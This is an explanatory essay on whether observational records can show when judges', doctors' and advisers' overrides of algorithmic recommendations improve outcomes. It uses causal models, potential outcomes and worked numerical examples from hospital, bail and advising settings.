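# Can observational data show when human overrides of an algorithm improve outcomes?

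## Overrides, outcomes and causal models

Courts, hospitals, universities and welfare offices use algorithms that recommend a decision but leave a person to make it. An override is a human decision that differs from the recommendation. For example, a judge overrides a risk tool when she detains a defendant it recommended releasing, and an emergency doctor overrides one when he admits a patient whose risk score indicated discharge. A followed case is one in which the person does what the algorithm recommended.

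Overrides are common, at least in court. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American judges consult before trial, turns nine recorded factors into a risk score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and such tools. It reports that in the first randomised field trial, judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, so they overrode roughly three in ten. The review finds only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

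Courts and hospitals already have records of what the algorithm recommended, what the person did and how the case turned out. These records are observational data, meaning that they describe decisions and outcomes as they occurred, without a researcher assigning anything. It is hard to tell from such data which overrides helped, because each case happens only once. When a doctor admits a patient against the recommendation, the hospital can see how the patient fares on the ward but not how the same patient would have fared at home.

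### The broken leg

The classic reason for allowing overrides comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a statistical table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero, but the table has no column for broken legs.

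Most of the evidence in Meehl's book, however, favors formulas over experts. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) reproduces his tally of 16 to 20 comparisons between the two. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) that covered 136 predictions. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and experts did substantially better in fewer than 6%.

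One study in the book comes close to a test of overrides. Melton had fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students right after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour, with several test results available. A formula with two inputs made smaller errors on average, even though the counsellors had more information. Counsellors who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though that result was only borderline significant, according to Pollock's excerpt.

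Meehl did not conclude that broken legs are a myth. His view was that an expert's exceptions need counting like anything else: once the expert commits to a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." Recht explains why formulas do so well under this kind of check. Sort past cases into groups with identical records. Within one group, a person who looks only at the record has no basis for telling one case from the next, so on average nobody working from the record can beat the single best answer for that group, and a good formula gives that answer. An override can therefore improve on a good formula only if the person knows something outside the record. (A bad formula is another matter, since a person may be able to correct it from the record alone.)

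However, an expert with extra information can still be less accurate overall than an algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show this with a small model in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded feature, an unrecorded feature and noise. The algorithm has only the recorded feature but weighs it exactly. The expert sees both features but registers only whether each is above or below zero. Under some distributions the algorithm is substantially more accurate, but the expert's guess still contains information that no algorithm limited to the recorded feature could supply. An expert's poor average accuracy is therefore weak evidence against any particular kind of override.

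### Notation, and 1,000 patients

Checking a forecast is fairly easy because a forecast does not by itself change the outcome it predicts. Melton could compare every prediction with the grade the student went on to earn. But admitting a patient or detaining a defendant changes what happens next, so judging whether the decision helped involves outcomes that never happened. Describing those outcomes requires some notation.

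| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The record: everything about the case that the algorithm has, such as age, charges or test results |
| R | The recommendation, which the algorithm computes from X |
| U | The unobserved context: information that bears on the outcome and that the person may see but the recorded data lack |
| D | The decision the person makes; an override is a case where D differs from R |
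| Y | The outcome, with 1 for good and 0 for bad |
| Y(d) | The potential outcome: the outcome the case would have under decision d, whether or not anyone took that decision |

U stands for the broken leg. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's expression of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples from court. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied college advisers who worked alongside an algorithmic early-warning system. They describe a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible. The adviser learned of it in conversation and arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. The condition was not in the administrative data.

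In an invented example, 1,000 emergency patients have identical records, so the algorithm recommends discharging all of them. Doctors discharge 800, of whom 720 do well. They override the algorithm and admit the other 200, of whom 150 do well. The decision D is 0 for discharge and 1 for admission. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(0) if discharged and Y(1) if admitted, and the hospital observes only the one that matches the decision.

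| | Patients | Do well if discharged, Y(0) = 1 | Do well if admitted, Y(1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed cases (doctors discharged them) | 800 | 720 (90%) | not observed |
| Overridden cases (doctors admitted them) | 200 | **? (the missing cell)** | 150 (75%) |

The missing cell is m, the number of admitted patients who would have done well if the doctors had sent them home. Whether these 200 overrides helped on balance depends on how m compares with 150, and the override effect is that comparison expressed as a difference of averages. The table also doesn't show how the 800 discharged patients would have done if the doctors had admitted them, but that matters only for whether the doctors should have overridden more often.

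### Confounding and the causal model

Comparing the two rows is not enough to show whether the overrides were harmful. The admitted patients did worse, 75% against 90%, but the doctors presumably did not choose those 200 patients at random. If they admitted the ones who looked frail, those patients would probably have done worse than the others whether or not they were admitted.

This is confounding, in which a common cause of the decision and the outcome makes them move together, apart from any effect of the decision. Schechtman and colleagues warn of it in their advising data. Advisers may direct help to students with troubles that the algorithm's inputs do not capture, so help can be associated with poor results even where it improved them. Confounding can also make a useless decision look good, if the people who receive it were going to do well anyway.

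A structural causal model sets out these relations as equations. Each variable gets an equation that says how it arises from its direct causes and from a noise term of its own, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Schechtman and colleagues build such a model from the record, the context, the adviser's action and the outcome. With the recommendation written out separately, the main equations are:

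- R = f(X)
- D = g(X, R, U, ε₁)
- Y = h(X, U, D, ε₂)

The functions f, g and h can take any form, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise. The graph of the model has one arrow for each direct cause:

- X → R, X → D, X → Y
- R → D
- U → D, U → Y
- D → Y

The missing arrows are also assumptions. There is no arrow from U to R because the algorithm does not have U. There is no arrow from R to Y because the graph assumes that a recommendation affects the patient only through what the doctor does. (In the version by Schechtman and colleagues, the arrow from X to the action also represents the algorithm's signal, which omits no information as long as R depends only on X.) Confounding is represented by the path D ← U → Y, which connects the decision to the outcome without using the arrow from D to Y.

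The 1,000 patients all have the same X and therefore the same R, so the split into 800 and 200 must have come from U or ε₁. U might be a tremor that the doctor noticed and that is relevant to recovery. The noise ε₁ covers anything that affects the decision but is unrelated to the patient's prospects, such as fatigue, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention. Alur and colleagues cite a finding by Eren and Mocan (2018) that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team. Recorded decisions alone don't show whether an override came from U or ε₁.

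### Seeing a decision and setting it

The causal model makes it possible to separate two quantities that ordinary language runs together. One is the share of patients who do well among those whom doctors discharged:

P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X = x) = 720/800 = 90%

This is a matter of seeing. The analyst looks at the patients for whom D happened to be 0 and counts. The other quantity is the share who would do well if someone discharged every patient with this record, regardless of what the doctors thought:

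P(Y = 1 | do(D = 0), X = x) = (720 + m)/1,000

The do-operator represents setting the decision. In the model, do(D = 0) replaces the equation for D with D = 0 and leaves all the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into D. U still affects how patients fare, but it no longer affects who goes home, so the path that produced the confounding is gone.

The two expressions are equal only if m is 180, meaning that the admitted patients would have done exactly as well at home as the patients doctors sent home. There is no general reason to expect that.

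For judging overrides even the second expression is not quite the right one, since it averages over all 1,000 patients. The interesting quantity concerns the 200 alone:

P(Y(0) = 1 | D = 1, X = x) = m/200

Potential-outcome notation is useful here because one expression can include both the decision doctors made and the one they did not. For example, it can represent the outcome that admitted patients would have had if doctors had discharged them.

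### Identification and selective labels

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, allows it only one possible value. The 75% is identified because it can be computed from the records. A million more patients of the same kind would make the estimates of the 90% and the 75% very precise, but they would not narrow the possible values of the corresponding share in the missing cell, which is not identified.

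We can calculate m if we add an assumption. Suppose that, among patients with the same record, the doctors' choice had no connection with how the patients would fare at home. Then the admitted patients would have done as well at home as the discharged ones did, and m is 180. This assumption is hard to accept here because it implies that the doctors noticed no broken legs, which are the reason for letting doctors override in the first place. More generally, Schechtman and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about U, two causal models can generate identical records but differ on whether a person's action drew on outside context and helped because of it.

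The hospital's records contain an outcome for every patient, but some data sets contain outcomes only for cases that received one of the decisions. Such data sets have selective labels. Bail is the standard example. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a court can observe whether a released defendant commits a new offence, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. An analyst might fill the blanks by giving each jailed defendant the reoffending rate of released defendants with the same X. But if judges also jail people because of U, the two groups differ even where their records match. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) used a similar method for a sentencing tool in Virginia, comparing people with the same risk score, and the review lists their study among those that acknowledge selective labels as a limitation but don't solve the problem.

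Because of selective labels, bail records are more informative about lenient overrides than harsh ones, at least when missed hearings and new arrests are the only outcomes that count. If a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining, the records show whether that defendant returned to court. The outcome under detention is easy to infer, because a detained defendant cannot skip a hearing. But when a judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, the records cannot show whether the defendant would have returned.

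## What makes an override beneficial

For the 200 admitted patients, the override effect depends on m, the number who would have done well at home. In general form it is:

E[Y(D) − Y(R) | D ≠ R]

Y(D) is the outcome under the person's decision, and the hospital has recorded this outcome. Y(R) is the outcome the same case would have had if the person had followed the recommendation. E is the average over overridden cases, where D ≠ R. For the hospital, the override effect is (150 − m)/200.

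### From the override effect to the team's gain

Call the doctors and the algorithm together the team, with the doctors making the final decision. The team's gain over the algorithm alone is the average outcome under the doctors' decisions, minus the average outcome if the hospital had simply carried out every recommendation. It has one part for overridden cases and one for followed cases:

E[Y(D)] − E[Y(R)] = P(D ≠ R) × E[Y(D) − Y(R) | D ≠ R] + P(D = R) × E[Y(D) − Y(R) | D = R]

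In a followed case D and R are the same decision, so Y(D) − Y(R) is zero and the second part disappears. This leaves a simple identity:

team's gain = override rate × override effect

The doctors overrode 20% of the recommendations. Here is the identity for two possible values of m:

| | 50% would have done well at home (m = 100) | 90% would have done well at home (m = 180) |
|---|---|---|
| Override effect | (150 − 100)/200 = +25 points | (150 − 180)/200 = −15 points |
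| Team's gain | 20% × 25 = +5 points | 20% × (−15) = −3 points |
| Patients who do well with the team | 870 of 1,000 | 870 of 1,000 |
| Patients who do well with the algorithm alone | 820 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, similarly split the value of a recommendation rule into the average outcome if people always followed it and the gain or loss from their departures. Like the causal graph, this split assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, with no arrow from R to Y. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, doctors watched patients more closely after admitting them against the algorithm's advice.

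The identity compares the team with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without any algorithm. If a recommendation changes a doctor's mind, for better or worse, the case counts as followed and adds nothing to the override effect. A positive override effect is therefore not enough for complementarity, where the team does better than both the doctor alone and the algorithm alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the comparison with unaided doctors as the average patient outcome if doctors have the tool for every patient minus the average if they never have it. This difference can change as doctors get used to the tool.

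The override effect also pools overrides that go in opposite directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in 948 cases and overrode it in 232. In 162 of these overrides, the judge released someone without a deposit where the tool recommended cash bail, and in the other 70 the judge did the reverse. Suppose the lenient overrides improved outcomes by 5 points on average and the harsh ones worsened them by 10 (invented figures). The overall effect would be an improvement of about half a point, even though the effect in each group is much larger.

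### One case, one kind of override, one person

People who ask whether an override was beneficial may be asking about one patient, overrides of a certain kind, or all of one doctor's overrides, and the answers can differ.

An override benefits a particular patient if Y(D) is better than Y(R) for that patient. A good outcome after admission isn't enough to show this, because the patient might have done just as well at home. If m is 180, at least 130 of the 150 admitted patients who did well would also have done well at home, since at most 50 of the 180 can be among the 50 admitted patients who did badly. Even if m is 100 and the overrides helped on average, at least 50 of the 150 patients who did well would have done so at home.

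In bail cases a good outcome after a harsh override is even weaker evidence. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe three groups of defendants from earlier work by Imai and colleagues (2023):

- Safe defendants would not engage in misconduct whether or not the judge released them.
- Preventable cases are defendants who would engage in misconduct only if released.
- Risky defendants would engage in misconduct either way.

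If a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant who would not have committed misconduct, no misconduct follows, but the detention has prevented nothing. A judge who looked only at outcomes could count every such detention as a success.

A bad outcome doesn't show that an override was a mistake either, since doctors may admit the patients with the worst prospects. If half of the admitted patients would have done well at home, admission raised their chances of doing well from 50% to 75%, even though they still did worse than the patients whom doctors sent home.

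The effect of a kind of override is an average over cases that share something, such as the same recorded information, the same direction of override or the same reason for it. This average can guide a policy, for example on whether doctors should admit patients who look frail. A beneficial average doesn't imply that every patient in the group benefited, and even a randomised trial cannot generally show how many did.

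Whether a person's overrides are beneficial depends on the average effect of all of them. Suppose m is 100 and two doctors made the 200 overrides. Doctor A made 150 with an average effect of +40 points, and Doctor B made 50 with an average effect of −20. The hospital's average is then (150 × 40 − 50 × 20)/200 = +25. The hospital gains from overrides overall, but it would gain more if Doctor B stopped making them.

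In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better.

### Expertly targeted action

The override effect measures whether overrides helped, whatever the reason. Schechtman and colleagues define a narrower concept, the expertly targeted action. An action is expertly targeted if it helps, the person chose it because of unobserved context, and that context makes it more helpful.

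Their definition takes the action and the context as yes-or-no variables. In the notation used here, D = 1 is the action and u is the context in the case at hand. The action is expertly targeted if it meets three conditions:

- Effective: P(Y = 1 | do(D = 1), X = x, U = u) > P(Y = 1 | do(D = 0), X = x, U = u). Acting gives this kind of case a better chance of a good outcome than not acting.
- Targeted: P(D = 1 | do(U = u), X = x) > P(D = 1 | do(U = 1 − u), X = x). The context makes the person more likely to act.
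- Heterogeneous: Δ(u) > Δ(1 − u), where Δ(u) = P(Y = 1 | do(U = u, D = 1), X = x) − P(Y = 1 | do(U = u, D = 0), X = x). The action does more good with this context than it would without it.

Here do(U = u) means setting the context itself, as if someone could give a patient a tremor or remove one without changing anything else about the patient.

One condition can hold when another fails. For example, suppose U is a tremor that 200 of the 1,000 patients have. The percentages in the table are the chances of doing well at home and after admission.

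| | Patients with a tremor | Patients without a tremor | Whom the doctors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three conditions | 50% at home, 75% admitted | 90% at home, 90% admitted | Only those with a tremor |
| Fails only "effective" | 90% at home, 75% admitted | 90% at home, 60% admitted | Only those with a tremor |
| Fails only "targeted" | 50% at home, 75% admitted | 90% at home, 90% admitted | Everybody |
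| Fails only "heterogeneous" | 70% at home, 75% admitted | 90% at home, 95% admitted | Only those with a tremor |

When the action is not effective, admission lowers the chances of patients with a tremor by 15 points and would lower the other patients' chances by 30. The doctors still admit the patients with a tremor. They are therefore choosing the patients whom admission harms least, but they would do better to admit nobody.

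When the action is not targeted, the doctors admit everybody, whether or not they have a tremor. Schechtman and colleagues give the example of an adviser who recommends the same course to every student. These overrides are still beneficial. The override effect is 5 points across 1,000 overrides, so the team gains 5 points. The gain is the same when the doctors admit only the 200 patients with a tremor, but admitting everybody takes 800 more beds. A rule that admitted every patient with this record would do just as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on the doctors seeing anything outside the record.

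When the effect of admission is the same for everybody, it adds 5 points for each patient. The doctors choose patients because of the tremor, and those patients benefit, but the tremor is unrelated to how much they benefit. In the advising example, this would be a course in which every student gets an A+. The doctors' policy leads to 870 good outcomes, whereas admitting everybody would lead to 910.

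An override can therefore be beneficial without being expertly targeted. A hospital deciding only whether to allow overrides needs to know the override effect. The conditions on targeting matter if it wants to know whether the benefit comes from something doctors notice that isn't in the record. If it does, a better rule based on the same record could not replace the doctors.

The definition compares acting with not acting. This comparison is clear in the hospital, where not admitting a patient means following the recommendation, but less clear in college advising, where an adviser who recommends a new timetable could instead have sent the student to an instructor or held no meeting. Schechtman and colleagues call deciding what to compare against "ultimately a normative choice" and suggest that analysts could weight the alternatives. The override effect avoids this problem as long as the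 algorithm recommends one definite action, because the comparison is then always with Y(R).

### How finely to describe the action

Whether an action counts as targeted can depend on how an analyst describes it. Schechtman and colleagues give the example of "recommending a schedule", which is not targeted if advisers do it for every student. But an adviser may still choose the schedule based on what a student told her, as with the student who could not walk long distances. The same action can count as targeted if the analyst describes it as "recommending a schedule with classrooms close together".

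The size of the override effect can also depend on how broadly the action is described. Suppose m is 100 and "admission" covers 120 patients who went to a cardiac unit and 80 who went to a general ward. The average effect might be +45 points for the cardiac unit and −5 for the general ward. If the hospital counted both as "admission", it would find an average effect of +25 and might encourage doctors to keep using both.

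Broad categories can leave out some of what people do. Ben-Michael and colleagues code each decision in Dane County as either cash bail or release without a deposit, but judges could also order monitoring, drug testing or staying away from certain places. If a judge released a defendant as recommended and added drug testing, the case would count as following the recommendation and contribute nothing to the override effect, even if the testing changed the outcome. Cash bail also doesn't always mean detention, since some defendants pay it and go free.

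Describing actions in more detail leaves fewer cases of each kind. At the extreme, every override is unique and there is nothing to average. The right level of detail depends on what the hospital or court intends to change. The average effect over all admissions is enough to decide whether doctors may overrule a discharge recommendation at all, but advice on where to send the patients requires a separate effect for each ward.

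### Accuracy and override rates

A person who predicts outcomes more accurately does not necessarily make better overrides. Ben-Michael and colleagues measure a judge's accuracy by what each defendant would do if released without a deposit. Imposing cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would otherwise have missed court or committed a new offence. But if the defendant would do the same under cash bail, the decision still counts as correct even though it doesn't change the outcome. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for outcomes both with and without cash bail requires stronger assumptions.

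The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose m is 150, so 75% of the admitted patients would have done well at home, compared with 90% of the discharged ones. The doctors were right that the admitted patients had worse prospects, but the override effect is zero because admission made no difference on average.

A person's accuracy when working alone is also different from how well she uses a recommendation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an algorithm's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both draw on the same evidence. In that model, the overlap between the person's information and the algorithm's partly determines whether a decision is best left to the person, the algorithm, or the person with the algorithm's help.

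Override rates are also a poor guide to whether overrides help. In the identity, the override rate affects the size of the team's gain or loss, but only the override effect determines whether it is a gain or a loss. If the hospital's doctors made half as many overrides with the same average effect, a gain of 5 points would shrink to 2.5, and a loss of 3 points would shrink to 1.5. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it at similar rates to judges who did worse.

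Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires, but Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. A high override rate may be a reason to look more closely at someone's decisions, but it cannot replace an estimate of the override effect.

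### Different thresholds

Some overrides come from disagreement about how much risk is acceptable, not about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues model a judge who ranks defendants by how likely she thinks they are to miss court or be arrested again, and releases everyone below some threshold. She may override the algorithm because she ranks defendants differently or uses a different threshold.

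Suppose 100 defendants are divided into five groups of 20, from safest to riskiest, and 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 people in these groups would engage in misconduct if released. The algorithm recommends releasing the four safest groups, in which 13 of 80 people, or 16%, would engage in misconduct. A stricter judge ranks the defendants the same way but releases only the three safest groups. She overrides 20 recommendations, and 7 of the 60 people she releases, or 12%, engage in misconduct.

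The lower rate may look like evidence of skill, but the algorithm would have produced exactly the same result if its designers had set it to release 60 people. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

ΔM = (misconduct rate among those the judge releases) − (misconduct rate among those the algorithm would release at the same release rate)

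ΔM is zero for the stricter judge. If another judge also released 60 people but only 5 of them engaged in misconduct, her ΔM would be about −3 points, and that difference would come from a better ranking.

ΔM and the override effect measure different things. The stricter judge's 20 overrides prevented 6 cases of misconduct and detained 14 people who would not have committed any. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly. Ben-Michael and colleagues give each failure to prevent misconduct a weight of 1 and each needless restriction a weight of ℓ. The overrides are then beneficial if 6 is greater than 14ℓ, which means ℓ must be below about 0.43. A judge with no special skill can therefore make beneficial overrides if the designers chose a poor threshold, and a skilled judge can make harmful ones by being too strict.

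### Different goals

People may also override an algorithm because they want something other than the outcome it predicts. The override effect can be positive for one outcome and negative for another, so an analyst has to choose the outcome before calling an override beneficial. McLaughlin and Spiess include costs in Y. Suppose m is 100 but each admission uses resources worth 0.3 of a good outcome. The override effect then falls from +25 points to −5, although the same number of patients do well.

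Bail is a relatively simple setting for this choice because, in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. If a judge releases some defendants for other reasons and this raises the misconduct rate among those she releases, she is doing worse by the legal standard, but she may still be good at predicting misconduct. She might also care more about new crimes than about missed hearings, in which case a measure that treats them equally would understate how well she does by her own standard.

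Sentencing is harder because judges may lawfully pursue several goals at once, while the algorithm often covers only some of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A judge might give an employed defendant a shorter sentence so that he can keep his job, a goal that a risk score leaves out. But departures were also associated with longer sentences for black defendants, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think may reflect bias. An analyst who measures only reoffending cannot tell from the override effect whether a judge was trying to save someone's job or was biased.

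## Context the algorithm cannot see

People override algorithms for many reasons, which the data rarely include. This makes the effect of overrides harder to measure, because the reason for an override affects which patients are in the overridden group and how those patients would have done without the override.

### Why people override

Some people override an algorithm because they have relevant information that it lacks. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who tells a clinician that he hasn't been taking his medication, a fact missing from his chart.

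Other people have the same information as the algorithm but use it better. In another example from Singh and colleagues, an experienced doctor decides against a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium level is 5.6. The algorithm also had that number, but the doctor thinks the algorithm gave it too little weight.

People may also have goals other than preventing the outcomes an algorithm predicts. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in the American pretrial system, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers calculate a defendant's risk score and send the judge a recommendation. Risk tools generally predict only rearrests and missed hearings, but one officer overrode recommendations to release homeless people who used heroin daily because she thought they might die. Another officer recommended against releasing people charged with rape,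 for fear of being blamed if one of them attacked someone else.

Bias is a fourth reason. Riley cites research suggesting that judges' overrides more often favor white defendants and go against black and Latino ones.

Finally, some overrides are noise. Singh and colleagues describe a nurse practitioner who refers a patient to a cardiologist because he has never started the recommended drug himself. This override stems from his inexperience rather than anything about the patient, so it counts as noise unless his patients tend to be unusually sick or healthy.

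Each reason would leave a different pattern in ideal data:

| Reason | Among patients with identical records | Across the whole data set |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Overridden patients have different prospects from followed ones | Overrides can occur with any record |
| Better use of the record | Each doctor treats all of them alike | Overrides cluster on certain records, such as those with high potassium |
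| Different goals | Overrides may not improve the measured outcome | Overrides cluster on features related to the other goal |
| Bias | Overrides depend on group membership or appearance | Override rates differ between groups with otherwise similar records |
| Noise | Overridden and followed patients have the same prospects on average | Override rates vary with the shift, the workload or the doctor |

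In real data, many of these patterns look the same. Private information and noise both lead doctors to treat patients with identical records differently. To tell them apart, an analyst would need to know how the admitted patients would have done at home, which nobody observed. Bias can also look like private information. If doctors admit more patients from one neighbourhood, the doctors may be prejudiced, or more of those patients may have told them they live alone. An officer who never recommends release on a rape charge may think the tool underestimates the danger, or may be worried about bad publicity. If only some doctors read the record well, their overrides can look random once an analyst pools everyone's decisions.

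### Override rates in hospitals

Clinicians override most computerised medication alerts. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. For drug interaction alerts, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* gives a range of 49% to 96% and a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports rates above 90% for medication alerts and warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss important alerts.

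These rates don't show whether the overrides helped. At one large academic medical center, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review classified 92% of the alerts as clinically insignificant. Suppose two doctors there each receive 100 alerts, of which 8 matter, and both have an override rate of 92%. One dismisses only the alerts that don't matter, while the other dismisses alerts at random and so misses about 7 of the 8 that do.

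Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that appears by accident when an outpatient clinician opens a patient's record. A clinician who dismisses it is not making a medical judgment.

Override rates also vary between specialties. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They also overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before. Rheumatologists may see more patients who already tolerate the drugs, or they may be more used to dismissing the alert.

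Asking clinicians for their reasons helps, but it can raise doubts about what counts as an override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 742 times, or 60%. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of these patients may have started the recommended treatment a week later, in which case the clinician delayed the treatment rather than rejecting it.

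### Why admitted patients can do worse even if admission helps

Outcomes seem to be a better test than override rates. In the hospital example, 75% of patients did well when the algorithm was overridden, compared with 90% when it was followed, so admission appears to have lowered the chance of a good outcome by 15 percentage points.

But suppose 240 of the 1,000 patients are frail in a way the record doesn't show. Frail patients have a 45% chance of doing well at home and a 70% chance if admitted. Everyone else has a 95% chance either way. The doctors notice most of the frail patients and admit 160 of them, along with 40 others.

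| | Discharged patients who did well | Admitted patients who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 36 of 80 (45%) | 112 of 160 (70%) |
| Not frail | 684 of 720 (95%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| All | 720 of 800 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Admission helps the frail patients and makes no difference to the others. The admitted patients still do worse overall, because 80% of them are frail, compared with 10% of the discharged patients. The hospital's data contain only the overall outcomes for admitted and discharged patients, not the outcomes by frailty.

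In general, for patients with the same record, the naive comparison adds together the override effect and a difference in prospects:

E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

Here m is 110, so 55% of the admitted patients would have done well at home. The override effect is 75 − 55 = +20 points and the difference in prospects is 55 − 90 = −35 points, which add up to −15 points.

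The advising data have the same problem, and Schechtman and colleagues point out that an analyst can't solve it just by looking for actions that correlate with good outcomes.

Bail data can be misleading in the same way. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied judges in four Utah counties who used the Public Safety Assessment. The table gives the share of defendants with a new arrest or citation within two years, in cases where the judge saw the tool's recommendation.

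| | Judge released without bail | Judge imposed cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 11.8% | 14.8% (harsh override) |
| Tool did not recommend release | 15.9% (lenient override) | 23.9% |

Judges would produce these differences if they imposed cash bail on the riskier defendants in each row, so the differences don't establish that harsh overrides increased crime or that lenient ones reduced it. Imai and colleagues warn that the raw figures can't show how often judges decided correctly.

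The opposite error occurs when people who were going to do well anyway ask for help. Schechtman and colleagues give the example of students who want advice on next term's timetable, who are probably already planning to come back. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students with identical records ask for this advice, and 190 of them (95%) enrol next term, compared with 640 of the other 800 (80%). If all 190 would have enrolled without the advice, it had no effect on enrolment, but the naive comparison shows a gain of 15 percentage points.

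Both kinds of selection can occur in the same data. An analyst who doesn't know how people came to receive help can't tell whether the comparison is too favorable or too harsh.

### A dilemma

The comparison would be fair if the doctors' choices had nothing to do with the patients' prospects. But that assumption also limits what the overrides can have achieved:

1. Comparing overridden and followed patients with the same record gives the override effect if, given the record, the decision is independent of the potential outcomes. In symbols, (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ D | X.
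2. If that is true, the doctors didn't choose patients using private information about how they would do at home or in hospital.
3. The average effect of admission is therefore the same for the patients they admitted and the patients they discharged.
4. So if the overrides were beneficial, the discharged patients would on average have done better in hospital too, and the recommendation was wrong for the whole group.
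5. The hospital could then correct the algorithm so that it recommends admission for this record, and nobody would need to override it.

Suppose instead that 90% of the 200 admitted patients and 75% of the 800 discharged patients did well. If the decision was independent of the potential outcomes, the override effect is +15 points. But then the hospital should admit all 1,000 patients, because about 900 would do well, compared with 780 now. The overrides would have been useful as an accidental experiment showing that the algorithm's recommendation was bad.

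If the doctors did use private information, their overrides may have achieved something that no rule based on the record could. But then the comparison generally doesn't measure how much the overrides helped. It is reliable only when the doctors add nothing that a better algorithm couldn't.

In a narrow set of cases, the comparison can still give the correct override effect, because that effect requires only that the admitted patients would have done as well at home as the discharged patients did. This condition is slightly weaker than the one in step 1, since it allows doctors to choose patients whom admission helps more. For example, suppose 90% of patients do well at home, 97% in a specialist unit and 85% on a general ward. The doctors admit a patient only when the specialist unit has a free bed, which happens for 200 of the 1,000 patients and is unrelated to their condition. The comparison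 then gives the correct effect of +7 percentage points, even though the doctors know about the bed and the algorithm doesn't. Admitting everybody would be worse than admitting nobody, because most patients would go to the general ward.

This works only if the private information affects how patients do after admission but not how they would do at home. Bed availability meets that condition, but frailty and most other things a doctor notices about a patient don't.

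### When researchers have the context too

Another possible reply is that there are often records of context that the algorithm doesn't use but a researcher can. For instance, the Georgia State advisers in the study by Schechtman and colleagues wrote notes on many of their meetings.

Incomplete notes remove only some of the confounding. In the frailty example, suppose nurses' notes mention frailty for half of the frail patients, regardless of whether doctors admitted them. If an analyst compares patients with the same notes and averages the results over those admitted, the estimated effect rises from −15 to about +2 points. The true effect is +20, but the analyst could not tell from the data how much confounding is left.

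If the notes mentioned every frail patient, the estimate would be correct. But then the algorithm could use the notes too, so the same dilemma would arise with the larger record. The hospital might not need the doctor to make the decisions, but it might still need her to observe patients, since an algorithm can use a note about a tremor only after someone has noticed the tremor and written it down.

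Imai and colleagues say they had all the information the Utah judges saw. The judges made their first bail decisions from files, without a hearing or any statement from the defendant or the lawyers. Each file contained the charges, a sworn police statement of a paragraph or two about the arrest and, in some cases, the tool's output. The researchers had randomised whether judges saw the tool's output, but not whether they imposed bail, so they still had to assume that the bail decision was independent of the potential outcomes, given the file. To adjust for the police statements, they used a language model to convert each one into numbers.

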